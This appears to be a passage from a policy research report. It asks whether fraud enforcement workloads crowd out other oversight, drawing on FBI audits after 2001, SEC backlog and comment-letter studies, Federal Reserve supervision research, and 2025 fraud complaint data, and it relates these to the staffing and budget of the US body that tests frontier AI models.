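Local police were poorly placed to take over the fraud cases. Many told the auditors they lacked the money and expertise, and some crimes crossed jurisdictions. One official in South Florida had stopped asking the FBI for help because it had turned him down so often. Others contacted the FBI only when a case exceeded the bureau's loss threshold. Requests for help can therefore fall because an agency often refuses them, and a manager who looked only at the requests might conclude that fraud had declined.

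The auditors' survey of state and local agencies suggests a much milder effect. On white-collar crime, 61 percent of respondents reported no effect from the FBI's new priorities, 9 percent a negative effect and 11 percent a positive one. The remaining 19 percent said the question did not apply to them. Only 1,265 of the 3,514 agencies replied, so those with the strongest views may be over- or under-represented.

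The survey and the interviews conflict less than they appear to. The survey asked whether the FBI's shift had affected each agency's own operations. A small police department that had never investigated bank fraud could truthfully report no effect, even if the FBI had stopped investigating bank fraud in its town altogether. The interviews gathered more detail, but the auditors chose some of the departments because they had reported an effect, good or bad, so their complaints are not typical of all police. Not everyone saw the change as a loss, either. A federal prosecutor in San Francisco was content for the FBI to pursue only the worst bank frauds, while his counterpart in Chicago wanted it to pursue smaller cases too.

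A year before the audit, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, had been more cautious. Its report *FBI Transformation* (2004) called the data inconclusive about the effect on drug, white-collar and violent crime enforcement. White-collar referrals from all federal agencies had fallen by only 6 percent, from 12,792 in fiscal 2001 to 12,057 in 2003, and violent-crime referrals had risen by 29 percent.

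The two reports differ mainly in scope. GAO counted every agency and every kind of white-collar crime over two years, and warned that its figures were short-term indicators. The Inspector General followed the FBI for longer and looked at particular frauds, where the cuts were deepest. GAO also reported that drug enforcement had supplied more than 80 percent of the agents the FBI moved permanently, which fits the Inspector General's finding that white-collar crime lost few positions on paper. The headline of Government Executive's *GAO: FBI's antiterrorism focus not harming traditional work* (2004) overstates the evidence, since inconclusive data cannot establish that there was no harm.

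The pressure on other criminal investigations also eased as the FBI grew. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation and Terrorism Investigations* cites 2011 testimony by the FBI's director, Robert Mueller, who estimated that the bureau had 10,000 agents on the streets before the September 11 attacks, with 30 percent on national security. He said it had since gained 4,000 agents and divided its effort equally between terrorism and other crime. On those figures, 7,000 agents worked on other crime both before and after the attacks.

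Mueller's numbers are round, and TRAC, a research centre that compiles federal enforcement data, gives a smaller increase, from 11,097 agents in 2001 to 13,812 in 2012. Applying his percentages to those totals would leave about 11 percent fewer agents on other crime. Either way, the crisis took a third of the agents from traditional crime within a few years and enlarged the bureau within a decade, much as Higgs's ratchet would predict, though the eventual growth did not help victims of fraud in 2004.

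### Did fraud increase?

The audits show that the FBI did less about fraud, but they are weaker evidence that terrorism was the only cause. The FBI had already reduced its agents working on telemarketing fraud from 60 to 52 in fiscal 2001, which was almost over when the attacks happened. Judicial Watch's *Federal Agencies Blame Terrorism For Investigation Decline*, which summarises research from Syracuse University, reports that agencies with little role in counterterrorism also referred far fewer cases. Referrals fell 67 percent at the Secret Service, 45 percent at the Postal Service and 36 percent at the tax authority, compared with 51 percent at the FBI. The Secret Service may be a poor comparison, because it also protects senior officials and the attacks could easily have added to that work. But the declines at the other two suggest that something besides terrorism was reducing referrals.

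Nguyen (2021), in *The Effectiveness of White-Collar Crime Enforcement*, deals with this problem by comparing different parts of the country, so that anything that reduced referrals equally everywhere would cancel out. Nguyen tests whether the FBI's shift weakened enforcement against white-collar crime, and whether such crime rose as a result.

Nguyen's reasoning has four steps:

1. The attacks abruptly changed the FBI's priorities, and they did so for reasons that had nothing to do with white-collar crime.
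2. The change was larger in some places than in others. Nguyen uses the size of the local Muslim population to capture this, on the reasoning that the FBI directed more of its new counterterrorism work to places where more Muslims lived. The method depends on where the FBI looked for terrorists, and it does not require that those places had more of them.
3. If counterterrorism displaced fraud work, field offices that shifted more of their attention should have reduced their white-collar referrals by more.
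4. If enforcement deters fraud, white-collar crime should then have risen by more in the areas those offices covered.

The comparison in the last step is a difference-in-differences. Suppose fraud rose by 30 percent where the FBI had shifted heavily and by 10 percent elsewhere. The 10 percent would stand for whatever was happening nationally, such as a recession, and the estimated effect of the shift would be the other 20 percentage points. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

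Both of Nguyen's predictions held. White-collar case referrals fell significantly more in offices that shifted more attention to counterterrorism. The areas those offices covered then had greater increases in wire fraud, illegal insider trading and fraud within financial institutions. This goes beyond the audits by linking the loss of investigators to more crime as well as fewer referrals. It is also consistent with the Inspector General's finding that no other agency had replaced the FBI on wire fraud or bank fraud.

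The audit's figures for individual offices make the reason for using the Muslim population clearer. Phoenix opened 66 percent fewer financial-crime cases in 2004 than in 2000, and New York City 24 percent fewer. It would be a mistake to blame counterterrorism for all of this 42-percentage-point difference, because New York is the centre of the American securities industry and the FBI had just made corporate fraud its top financial priority. Managers elsewhere may have moved agents more willingly if they had little serious fraud to investigate. Managers' choices do not determine the size of the local Muslim population, so it is a cleaner measure of how strongly the new priorities affected each place.

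Nobody can directly test the method's assumption that white-collar crime would have changed by the same amount in both kinds of area without the attacks. American Muslims are not spread evenly across the country. If many live near large cities, where banks and brokers are also concentrated, the many financial booms and scandals of the early 2000s could have produced the same pattern by affecting those cities more strongly.

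Researchers usually check the assumption by testing whether the two groups of areas followed similar trends before the event, and whether the result holds after adjusting for differences in the local economy. Similar earlier trends would make the assumption more believable, but they could not rule out a new influence that arrived in 2001. The bankruptcy of the energy company Enron is a particular concern because it came within months of the attacks and changed how the FBI handled corporate fraud.

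Fewer investigators normally find fewer frauds, so if Nguyen had found a fall in recorded crime, it would have meant little. An increase is harder to attribute to a change in detection, provided the data do not come from the FBI's own caseload.

Nguyen cites two earlier studies that use terrorism to estimate how police affect crime. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2004) used police deployment after a terrorist attack, and Klick and Tabarrok (2005) used changes in the terror alert level. Nguyen extends this established approach to crimes that are much harder to see from the street.

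Nguyen's study supports the claim that a displaced task gets done less, but its finding about the resulting harm applies less well to frontier AI, because the harm depends on who was being watched. There are many fraudsters, and some presumably notice when enforcement drops. The handful of AI developers might also behave differently under weaker oversight, but they have reputations to protect and customers who can leave. The next section covers evidence on overloaded securities regulators, which is closer to the supervision of large companies.

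### The move to immigration enforcement

A second American case began in 2025, when the government moved federal investigators to immigration enforcement. It is much less well documented than the first, and the available figures differ greatly in quality.

The most systematic count of financial-fraud prosecutions is *Trends in White Collar Crime 2025* (2026), by the consultancy Brattle. It covers cases from 2016 to 2025 at two of the most important offices, the Justice Department's Fraud Section and the US Attorney's Office in Manhattan. Brattle found a sustained decline and links it to changes in leadership and staffing and to a shift in priorities toward national security, public funds and consumer protection.

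Law360's *Data Reveals Pivot In Feds Financial Fraud Priorities* (2026) describes the 2025 reorganisation of the Fraud Section. The section grew to 200 lawyers, partly because the department closed its Consumer Protection Branch and reassigned many of its prosecutors. But the market fraud unit's capacity for market fraud work fell by about a third. Some of that capacity went to other kinds of fraud, so the fall doesn't measure the effect of immigration enforcement. The department also directed FBI resources away from some white-collar investigations.

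The size of the diversion itself is harder to check. *Feds White Collar Crime Enforcement Retreat Raises Alarms* (2026), also from Law360, gives a figure of about 25,000 diverted agents. That is far more agents than the FBI had in 2012, so the figure must cover several agencies. Nobody can work out from it how many fraud investigations were lost without knowing how long each agent was away and what work each one left.

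In January 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren, Representative Dan Goldman and 28 colleagues wrote to the inspectors general of five federal bodies about the diversion of white-collar investigators to Immigration and Customs Enforcement. According to Brattle, they asked how many white-collar cases the agencies had opened, closed or suspended, and charged since 20 January 2025. The letter is evidence of concern, and its questions show which figures were still unknown. Answers would provide something like the 2005 audit's figures for this episode.

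Even complete figures would need careful interpretation, because federal fraud cases were declining well before 2025. Handberg (2025) reports that the number of people charged with federal fraud offences fell 32 percent, from 9,566 in 2017 to 6,462 in 2024. The number dropped in the first year of the pandemic, recovered in 2021 and then fell every year. Using 2017 as the baseline for 2025 would wrongly count that earlier decline as an effect of immigration enforcement.

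There is also reason to doubt that the 2025 shift is a natural experiment. The 2001 attacks came from outside the government, but in 2025 the same administration chose both to pursue immigration and to change its priorities in white-collar enforcement. If it wanted fewer market fraud prosecutions anyway, they might have fallen even if no agents had been reassigned. Comparing field offices that lent many agents with those that lent few would help, but only if the offices didn't decide how many to lend based on how much they valued fraud work.

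### Disorder

Unlike a permanent change in priorities, riots such as those in Britain in August 2024 require many police officers on the streets only for a short time, and those officers can then return to their usual work. A fraud inquiry can often wait a fortnight, although stolen money may be gone by then. The danger is that temporary moves become routine. At the FBI, nearly half of the fall in agents working on traditional crime came from moves that were never part of the staffing plan. Riots would hardly ever require people who test AI models, so they would affect frontier oversight mainly through budgets and ministers' time.

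### Fraud as the work that gives way

The argument that fraud weakens frontier AI oversight depends on work on one threat being able to displace work on another, and the FBI's records are good evidence that this can happen. But the records fit poorly with the argument's fourth premise, that institutions protect fraud work by cutting other work, because after 2001 the FBI did the opposite. The more recent American evidence has gaps, but it suggests the same pattern as the FBI's records.

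The FBI's shift to terrorism fits especially poorly with the idea that complaints give fraud an advantage. Fraud had many victims, and local police asked for help on their behalf, yet the FBI gave priority to terrorism, which involved far fewer incidents but could do much more harm. Frontier AI resembles terrorism more than fraud in that respect. A government that took the danger from frontier models as seriously might well leave small frauds uninvestigated so that it could examine the models.

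The FBI changed course after the attacks had killed nearly 3,000 people, so its response is weak evidence of how agencies divide their effort in ordinary years. Before the attacks, a quarter of the FBI's field agents worked on terrorism-related matters and three-quarters on crime. Governments may likewise prioritise overseeing frontier AI only once something has gone badly wrong. Until then, fraud might remain the priority simply because agencies already have staff working on it.

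Agencies can also move investigators to fraud when it becomes urgent. After Enron's collapse, the FBI increased its corporate-fraud agents by 62 percent while it was moving agents to counterterrorism. This is the case's best evidence that fraud can win a contest for resources, but those resources seem to have come partly from other fraud work. Corporate fraud gained 99 agents while small bank frauds lost 91.

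AI-enabled fraud would probably need a scandal of similar size to get the same treatment. A deepfake that brought down a bank might be enough. But most scams take modest sums from many people and are much closer to the cases the FBI stopped investigating.

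## Statistical studies of overloaded regulators

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises public companies, which file regular reports and employ lawyers to answer its questions. Its work therefore resembles the oversight of AI developers more closely than the FBI's pursuit of fraudsters did. The SEC also handles enough cases for researchers to compare what its staff do when they are busy and when they are not.

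Its Division of Enforcement investigates suspected violations and seeks penalties. Its Division of Corporation Finance reads companies' reports and sends "comment letters" asking them to explain or correct something.

### Cases that busy investigators leave alone

A restatement is a company's correction of accounts it has already published. The mistake may be innocent, but a restatement often draws the SEC's attention. Bonsall, Holzman and Miller (2024), in *Wearing out the Watchdog*, tested whether the SEC's offices investigate fewer of these companies when those offices already have many cases open. The SEC keeps its investigations confidential, so researchers long had no way to measure its workload. Using a newer dataset of the dates on which formal investigations opened and closed, the three calculated how many cases each office had open at any time. They then compared restatements that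 fell to busy offices with those that fell to quieter ones.

In *The Impact of SEC Case Backlog on Investigations*, a post on CLS Blue Sky Blog, the three researchers report that a fairly ordinary rise in backlog, of one standard deviation, made an office 10.4 percent less likely to investigate a restatement. An office that would normally have investigated 100 companies with restatements would have investigated about 90. In a 2019 version of the paper, Bonsall and colleagues found that backlog reduced new investigations after several kinds of event that commonly prompt them.

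The investigations that busy offices did open took longer, and the same rise in backlog made them 19.4 percent less likely to end in enforcement action. When the SEC did act, it imposed smaller penalties. If an office stayed that busy from the restatement to the end of the case, the lower chances of investigation and of enforcement would together reduce the number of restatements ending in enforcement by about 28 percent.

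The SEC neglected some cases more than others. It had publicly named several priorities, including revenue recognition (when a company counts a sale as income), insider trading and large losses to shareholders. Bonsall and colleagues found no evidence that backlog affected cases involving revenue recognition or heavy selling by top executives. But busy offices were less likely to investigate the restatements with the largest shareholder losses. Those investigations take longer, so they tie up staff whom a busy office needs for other work.

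The FBI did almost the reverse after 2001, when it dropped small fraud cases and kept large ones, possibly because it set minimum loss amounts that field offices could apply to new cases immediately. The SEC had only said that large losses mattered. A general statement of priorities may not be enough to protect slow work.

Annual deadlines can also favour quick cases. The SEC brings a surge of cases every September, the last month of its financial year, according to the accounting researcher Matthew Kubic in Texas McCombs' *Securities Watchdogs Bark More, Bite Less*. Most are administrative cases, which the SEC has been able to try in-house. Kubic says many such cases are easier to fit in at the end of the year because they are quick and the SEC nearly always wins. He expects the surge to shrink because the Supreme Court has since ruled that defendants may have a jury trial.

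The main reason to doubt that backlog causes these effects is that offices do not become busy at random. Bad management would slow an office's work on its cases, creating a backlog, and might also lead it to open fewer new cases and win a smaller share of them. Another possibility is that a larger share of restatements are trivial when there are many of them, so offices are right to ignore more. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that the cases they dropped included those that had cost shareholders the most.

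The researchers also found modest evidence that companies that escaped investigation while an office was busy later manipulated their accounts more, and had worse-performing shares, than companies the SEC had investigated in quieter periods. Private lawsuits did not make up for the lost enforcement. Shareholders are more likely to sue after the SEC has acted, so a larger backlog indirectly led to fewer class actions.

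The SEC may now be under similar pressure. The law firm Parker Poe (2025) predicted in November that the SEC would become more selective about which restatements it reviewed, because it had fewer staff and more restatements to review.

### Questions about terrorism and missed accounting errors

After the September 11 attacks, Congress told the SEC to examine what companies disclosed about business with U.S.-designated state sponsors of terrorism. Reviewers in the Division of Corporation Finance, who were already checking the same companies' accounts, took on the job. In one letter they asked Kraft Heinz about a news report that its ketchup was on sale in Cuba. According to Texas McCombs' *SEC's Terrorism Focus Hinders Financial Oversight*, such questions appeared in 2.2 percent of comment letters in 2005 and 8.4 percent in 2016.

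*State sponsors of terrorism disclosure and SEC financial reporting oversight* (Hills, Kubic and Mayew, 2021) examined whether questions about state sponsors of terrorism led SEC reviewers to miss accounting errors. It is the closest available analogue to the argument about fraud and frontier AI, because legislators had given a new task to people who already had a technical one.

The working paper *SEC Disclosure Regulation of State Sponsors of Terrorism and Financial Reporting Oversight* (Hills, Kubic and Mayew, 2020) gives the fullest figures. It covers 17,818 SEC reviews of 5,927 companies, and 755 of those reviews included a question about terrorism. The researchers identified companies that later restated the accounts under review. They credited the SEC with catching the error if the restatement came during the review or within 135 days of it and concerned a topic the reviewers had raised.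 They compared reviews with and without a terrorism question, controlling for the company's size and finances, its auditor, the number of reviewers, and the SEC branch and year.

| Reviews compared | Average share in which the SEC caught an error | Change when the letter mentioned terrorism | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reviews | 3.2% | −1.4 points | −45% |
| Excluding foreign companies | 3.4% | −2.0 points | −58% |
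| Accounts known to contain an error | 26.8% | −11.8 points | −44% |
| Accounts known to contain a severe error | 36.9% | −23.9 points | −65% |

The last two rows matter most, because those reviews certainly had something to find. The published version, *When the SEC Asks About Terrorism, It Misses Financial Misreporting* (Mayew, Hills and Kubic, 2021), gives similar results. The SEC detected 31.1 percent of severe errors, but only 10.6 percent when the letter asked about terrorism.

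The effect on the SEC as a whole was much smaller, because few letters mentioned terrorism. A fall of 1.4 percentage points across 755 reviews is about 11 missed errors in twelve years, while the SEC caught an error in roughly 570 reviews. An added task can seriously damage the reviews it affects and barely change an agency's totals.

Hills and colleagues recognise that the companies in the two groups may differ. A company with complicated international operations is more likely to have dealings in Iran or Sudan, and its accounting errors may also be harder to find. Such differences affect the results, because the estimated fall across all reviews is 45 percent with the adjustments and 77 percent without them.

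To deal with this problem, the researchers adjusted for each company's permanent characteristics, and they matched companies that had received a terrorism question with similar ones that had not. The result held in both analyses. They also calculated that unmeasured factors would have to matter between 3.5 and 6.1 times as much as all the measured ones to make the result statistically insignificant. Reviewers also asked these companies fewer questions about accounting, whereas they should have asked more if complexity were the explanation.

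Another test used the number of terrorist attacks worldwide in the 90 days before each review. Attacks made the SEC more likely to ask about terrorism, and there is no obvious reason they would make a company's accounts harder to check. This test also found that terrorism questions reduced detection. This evidence is limited because the number of attacks varied mostly from year to year, so the test could not fully adjust for other things that changed over the same years. If the SEC was getting worse at finding errors for an unrelated reason while terrorism was rising, that decline could look like an effect of the terrorism questions.

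Even if the questions displaced accounting work, the letters can't show why. Reviewers may have run out of time, or their managers may have told them to put less effort into accounting. The study also doesn't measure the benefits of asking about terrorism, so it can't show that the SEC made a bad choice.

Hills and colleagues then repeated the analysis for questions about other risks that companies face, which appeared in about a tenth of the remaining letters. These questions had no significant effect on the detection of errors. Letters with them also raised more accounting topics than other letters. In the published version, Hills and colleagues conclude that work on other issues complements the review of accounts.

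This comparison makes it unlikely that every extra topic crowds out accounting. It also gives some support to the view that fraud work could help frontier AI oversight, since questions about other risks went together with better coverage of accounting. But some reviewers may be more thorough and ask more questions about everything, in which case the questions about other risks did not cause the improvement.

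### Accountants and lawyers

One explanation for the difference is that questions about terrorism needed different expertise. Hills and colleagues obtained the names of the division's employees through a freedom of information request and matched them with federal payroll records. Between 2005 and 2015 the share of accountants fell from 51 to 44 percent, while the share of lawyers rose from 36 to 43 percent. The total number of staff showed no clear trend.

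Accountants were better than lawyers at finding errors. Each additional accountant on a review raised the chance of catching one by about 1 percentage point, a large increase relative to the average of 3.2 percent. Each additional lawyer lowered it by about 0.3 points, although that estimate is only weakly significant. Lawyers were also more likely to ask about terrorism, but those questions account for only 0.04 points of the effect of adding a lawyer and 0.03 points of the effect of adding an accountant.

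Replacing accountants with lawyers would therefore probably have caused the SEC to miss some errors even without the terrorism work. The change in staff coincided with that work, but the SEC may have hired more lawyers for other reasons.

An AI regulator could lose technical capacity in the same way if a wave of scams led it to replace departing machine-learning engineers with fraud lawyers. The damage would outlast the scams because the regulator could not quickly replace the lawyers with engineers.

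### Predictable and unexpected surges

*How Busyness Influences SEC Compliance Activities* (Gunny and Hermis, 2020) compares companies whose financial years end in December with companies whose financial years end in other months. More than 70 percent of the companies in the study end their year in December, so their annual reports reach the SEC at around the same time. The data cover 26,620 annual reports from 2005 to 2013, of which 7,386 received a comment letter.

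The seasonal rush had mild effects. When the SEC was busy, it was 1.56 percent less likely to send a comment letter, and it took longer to send the letters it did write, which arrived on average 152 days after the report. Letters sent in busy periods were more likely to concern revenue recognition or to lead to a restatement, which suggests that reviewers concentrated on serious problems. Gunny and Hermis found no evidence that reviewers missed more of these problems when busy. Among the companies that the SEC had most likely reviewed, restatements that its letters had not prompted were no more common after busy periods.

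Gunny and Hermis had to estimate part of this process, because the SEC doesn't disclose which reports it reviewed but sent no letter about. The comparison depends heavily on adjustments for the kind of company. In the raw data, companies with a December year-end were more likely to receive a letter, because they tend to be larger and the SEC pays more attention to large companies. If the adjustment for size is imperfect, a difference of 1.56 percent could easily be wrong.

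A rush that comes every year is also easy to prepare for. A former SEC employee told Gunny and Hermis that the offices hired temporary staff for it. Steady growth in AI-enabled fraud could be similarly predictable, but a new scam that spread within weeks would give an office no time to hire anyone.

Ege, Glenn and Robinson (2020), in *Unexpected SEC Resource Constraints and Comment Letter Quality*, studied surges that are harder to predict. The SEC's Division of Corporation Finance reviews regular company reports as well as documents for stock market listings and acquisitions, which often come in waves. They compared comment letters about regular reports written when the number of listing and acquisition documents was abnormally high with letters written when it was low.

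During the waves, the letters about regular reports were of lower quality, as measured by the work that went into them, their contents and the companies' responses. Investors also seem to have been worse off. In the quarter after the SEC closed a review conducted during a wave, share prices responded less to the company's reported earnings, and investors differed more in what they knew about the company.

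These waves tend to come when markets are booming, and the boom could explain the results instead. In a boom, companies may report differently, and share prices may respond differently to their earnings, whatever the SEC does. An abnormally high number of documents measures unexpected work better than the calendar does, but it may also reflect the state of the economy.

The study's setting is closer to a surge in fraud than the December rush is. Companies that want to list their shares are waiting for the SEC to respond, while hardly anyone is waiting for it to review last year's accounts. Fraud victims would press an office for a response as those companies do, while hardly anyone would press it to test frontier AI.

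The Sarbanes-Oxley Act partly protects reviews of regular reports by requiring the SEC to review every company at least once every three years. Ege and colleagues' results suggest that this requirement does not guarantee a good review. A law requiring an office to test every new frontier model might likewise fail to guarantee good tests.

### The shadow cost of a supervisor's time

*Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend, 2022) puts a value on staff time at the Federal Reserve, whereas the SEC studies estimate only how much work suffers when staff are busy. The Liberty Street Economics figures given earlier come from the same research project as the paper, so the two sources are not independent evidence that bank examiners are a shared pool.

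In their model, each of the twelve Federal Reserve districts has a fixed number of supervisory hours a year. It divides them among its banks to reduce the chance that any of them gets into distress, and it gives some banks more weight than others. The best division satisfies the same condition for every bank in the district:

weight of the bank × fall in its chance of distress from one more hour = shadow cost of an hour

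If one more hour achieved more at bank A than at bank B, the district could do better by moving an hour from B to A. It should stop moving hours only when the gains are equal. The shadow cost is that common gain, which is what the district gives up elsewhere when it spends one more hour on any one bank.

As an invented example, suppose all banks have equal weight and another 100 hours at any bank in a district would prevent 0.02 cases of distress. The shadow cost of 100 hours is 0.02 cases. If the same hours would prevent 0.05 cases in a neighbouring district, moving them there would prevent 0.03 more cases. Eisenbach and colleagues found that the shadow cost differed between districts and that this raised the average risk of distress.

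The shadow cost of an examiner's time is what an extra hour of it is worth to the supervisor. It rises in a crisis, when more banks need attention, even if the examiner's pay stays the same. It is zero when supervisors have time to spare. The argument about fraud requires a binding budget, which means one where the shadow cost is above zero.

Working out how much supervision helps is difficult because supervisors spend more time on banks that are already in trouble. The riskiest banks receive more than three times as many hours as the safest, so a simple comparison could suggest that supervision causes distress. Eisenbach and colleagues therefore looked for reasons why a bank might receive more or fewer hours that had nothing to do with its own condition:

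- Other banks in its district needed more attention, which left fewer hours for this one.
- It was among the largest banks in its district, and so received more attention than a bank of the same size elsewhere.
- It was small, simple and well rated, so supervisors had to examine it only every two years and spent more hours on it in those years.

All three methods gave consistent results. Doubling the hours spent on a bank reduced its chance of severe stress the following year by 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 5.3 percent. For the riskiest banks the reduction was 8 points.

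The Federal Reserve increased its supervisory staff by about half after the financial crisis of 2007–09. The researchers estimate that if it had had its 2014 staff in 2007, distress would have been about 10 percent lower during the crisis and its immediate aftermath. Higgs's ratchet would predict this growth in staff after a crisis, but it was too gradual to match the sudden rise in risk.

Supervisors also moved time from small banks to large ones. According to the model, this reduced risk at large banks but increased it more at small ones, so average risk across all banks rose.

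That doesn't necessarily make the change a mistake. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are 20 large banks and 80 small ones, each with a 5 percent chance of distress. Supervisors then shift hours from the small banks to the large ones, and the chance falls to 4 percent at the large banks and rises to 6 percent at the small ones. The expected number of banks in distress rises from 5 to 5.6. But if distress does one unit of damage at a small bank and ten at a large one, the expected damage falls from 14 units to 12.8. Eisenbach and colleagues don't claim to know how heavily to weight distress at each kind of bank.

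The method that relies on the needs of other banks in the district is the most open to doubt. A regional slump could leave supervisors short of time and make every local bank more likely to fail, which would exaggerate the benefit of supervision. The other two methods are less exposed to this problem, so their agreement is reassuring. The estimate for a fully staffed Federal Reserve is less certain than the effect of extra hours, because it depends on the model correctly describing how supervisors would have used additional staff.

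An office responsible for both fraud and frontier AI would face a similar choice about how much weight to give each, and its timesheets would show the weights it actually used, as the Federal Reserve's did.

### How far the findings apply to frontier AI

In all these studies, the competing tasks drew on the same staff, so the findings are relevant only to a government that gives fraud and frontier AI oversight to one office, or regularly lends staff between the offices responsible for them. Gunny and Hermis note that even within the SEC, the two divisions have separate budgets and employees, so a backlog of investigations in one does not directly take reviewers from the other.

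Sharing staff can also help the busiest offices. On the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Bonsall and colleagues recommend that the SEC make it easier to move investigators to offices with large backlogs. That would be sensible where investigators do much the same work everywhere. For a small team that tests AI models, the ban on lending staff that follows from Holmstrom and Milgrom's model may be safer.

Frontier AI oversight would be vulnerable in an office that also handles fraud, because much of the oversight work is slow. An investigation into whether a developer concealed a dangerous capability would probably take months of technical work, like the SEC's cases with the largest shareholder losses. An overloaded office might therefore keep up its routine checks of developers' paperwork and put off more important investigations like this one.

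The studies don't show that an overloaded regulator would put fraud ahead of its other work. In the study of terrorism questions, the work that suffered was checking company accounts, which helps to uncover fraud. Congress had given accounting reviewers an extra job that required different skills, and a legislature could do the same to a body that tests frontier models by telling it to evaluate deepfake detectors or advise the police on scams. The results for other risks suggest that an extra job need not be harmful if it uses skills the testers already have.

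The size of the effects is harder to apply to frontier AI oversight. A 10 percent fall in the chance of an investigation is meaningful for an agency that deals with thousands of companies. But an office that oversees five developers makes few decisions about whether to investigate, and a single determined manager could outweigh any general tendency. A small office might also notice more easily what it had left undone.

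Bonsall and colleagues' results on lobbying may be more relevant to an office of that kind. They found that busy SEC offices were less likely to investigate companies that had restated their accounts if those companies had recently lobbied the government. They suggest that lobbying may be more useful to companies that have misreported their accounts when the regulator is overloaded. If the same is true of AI, a surge in fraud could weaken oversight most for the developers with the most political influence.

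## Agency records: the fraud workload and the staff who oversee frontier AI

Fraud can crowd out frontier AI oversight only where the two share staff, money or leaders. Laws and budgets show fairly clearly where they do. The size of the fraud workload is harder to establish, because agencies publish far more about victims' losses than about how their staff spend their time.

### Complaints that mention AI

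The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted AI-related complaints for the first time in 2025. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million. They made up 2.2 percent of the just over a million complaints the centre received that year and 4.3 percent of the $20.9 billion in total losses. There are no figures for earlier years, so these data don't show whether AI-enabled fraud is growing.

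The AI-related complaints involved larger sums mainly because so many concerned investment scams, which are expensive with or without AI. Outside investment scams, the average loss was about $14,500 for AI-related complaints and $13,100 for all complaints. The share of complaints that mentioned AI also varied greatly between types of crime:

| Type of crime | All complaints | AI-related | Share |
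|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% |
| Employment scams | 24,688 | 691 | 2.8% |
| Romance and similar scams | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% |
| Extortion | 89,129 | 1,764 | 2.0% |
| Impersonation of government officials | 32,424 | 260 | 0.8% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% |

These shares are approximate, because the FBI's full list of crime types accounts for only about 13,500 of the AI-related complaints.

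The differences probably reflect what victims notice more than how criminals use AI. Someone who lost money to an investment scam may have watched a video of a celebrity and learned later that it was fake. A phishing email, which tricks the reader into giving away a password or other data, looks much the same whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. If AI wrote the messages behind a quarter of the phishing complaints, phishing alone would add about 47,000 AI-related complaints and more than triple their total.

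The FBI also suggests that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. It points out that losses to all investment scams exceeded $8 billion, compared with $632 million for the AI-related ones. This is weak evidence, because the gap would look the same if most of those scams had used no AI.

The label can also inflate the count of AI-enabled fraud, because it covers any complaint that refers to AI. That would include a complaint about a fake investment in an AI company, even if the fraudster did not use AI. Some of the labelled complaints, such as the 763 about harassment or stalking, are not about fraud.

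A more serious problem for the argument about crowding out is that a fraud involving AI may not be an additional fraud. If a gang that used to write its own emails now uses a chatbot but reaches the same number of victims, the police have no more work than before. To measure the work that AI adds, researchers would need to know how much fraud there would have been without it, and they could not learn that even from perfectly accurate complaints.

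Estimates of unreported fraud don't solve this problem either. The Consumer Federation of America put the true cost of online scams and crimes in 2025 at $148.2 billion, including $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both figures are about seven times the FBI's. The AI estimate therefore seems to be the FBI's figure scaled up for victims who never complain, but not for those who complained without knowing that the fraudster had used AI.

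### Losses and staff time

Between 2020 and 2025, complaints to the FBI's centre rose by 27 percent, while reported losses increased fivefold. An agency that measured its workload by losses would therefore greatly overestimate how many more staff it needed to read complaints.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has seen a similar increase in losses. People reported losing about $16 billion to fraud in 2025, a record and about 25 percent more than in 2024 (FTC, 2026). An FTC official attributed part of the increase to a sharp rise in the number of people who lost $100,000 or more (The Spokesman-Review, *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*). One $200,000 loss adds as much to the total as a thousand $200 losses, but gives the FTC only one report to read. The FTC's database also includes reports from other government agencies, so adding its total to the FBI's would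 probably count some losses twice.

Very few reports become cases. The FTC received about 3 million reports in 2025 and brought 40 law enforcement actions against fraudulent schemes in its 2025 financial year, or one for every 75,000 reports. A single action can concern thousands of victims, so the FTC did not necessarily ignore the other reports. If reports doubled, the FTC could keep the same staff and bring the same number of cases by becoming twice as selective.

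Someone still has to sort the reports, and the FBI's centre receives almost 3,000 complaints a day. Some of the surges in complaints that Schmitz and colleagues collected suggest that AI may add to this work even where fraud is stable. Longer complaints also take longer to read, but they count the same as short ones in the FBI and FTC totals.

In England and Wales, fraud makes up around 40 percent of crime in official surveys of people, but only about 1 percent of police staff work on it. The police have coped mostly by leaving frauds uninvestigated, which is bad for victims but means that fraud has taken few officers away from other work.

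Staff hours, like those used in the Inspector General's 2005 audit of the FBI, would be a much better measure than losses, but they would be difficult to assemble for the whole US government. At least 13 federal agencies work to counter scams, each largely independently, according to GAO's *Government-wide Strategy Expeditiously Needed to Counter Scams* (2026).

### CAISI's money and staff

CAISI, the American body that tests frontier models, is tiny compared with the agencies that handle fraud. In 2026 the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It receives $10 million a year, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, puts the center's 2026 operating budget at about $15 million, because it also had a $10 million loan to spend over two years.

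CAISI may struggle to get another such loan. The money came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for computer projects across the federal government. The House and Senate have each proposed only $5 million in new money for the whole fund in 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*. Since May 2025 the fund's managers have also given priority to projects that can repay in full, which would be hard for CAISI because it sells very little.

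The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year for all the work on advanced AI that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it:

| Work | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million |
| Running tests and following AI progress at home and abroad | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | $10.2 million |
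| Bringing outside experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Computing, contractors, managers and other costs | About $32 million |

The estimate comes from an organisation that wants the government to do this work, and some of the tasks, such as representing the United States in international standards bodies, are only loosely related to testing dangerous models. The institute also describes a minimal version of CAISI that would run basic tests for $26 million. The White House asked Congress for $27 million for 2027, so the administration itself appears to think the present budget is too small.

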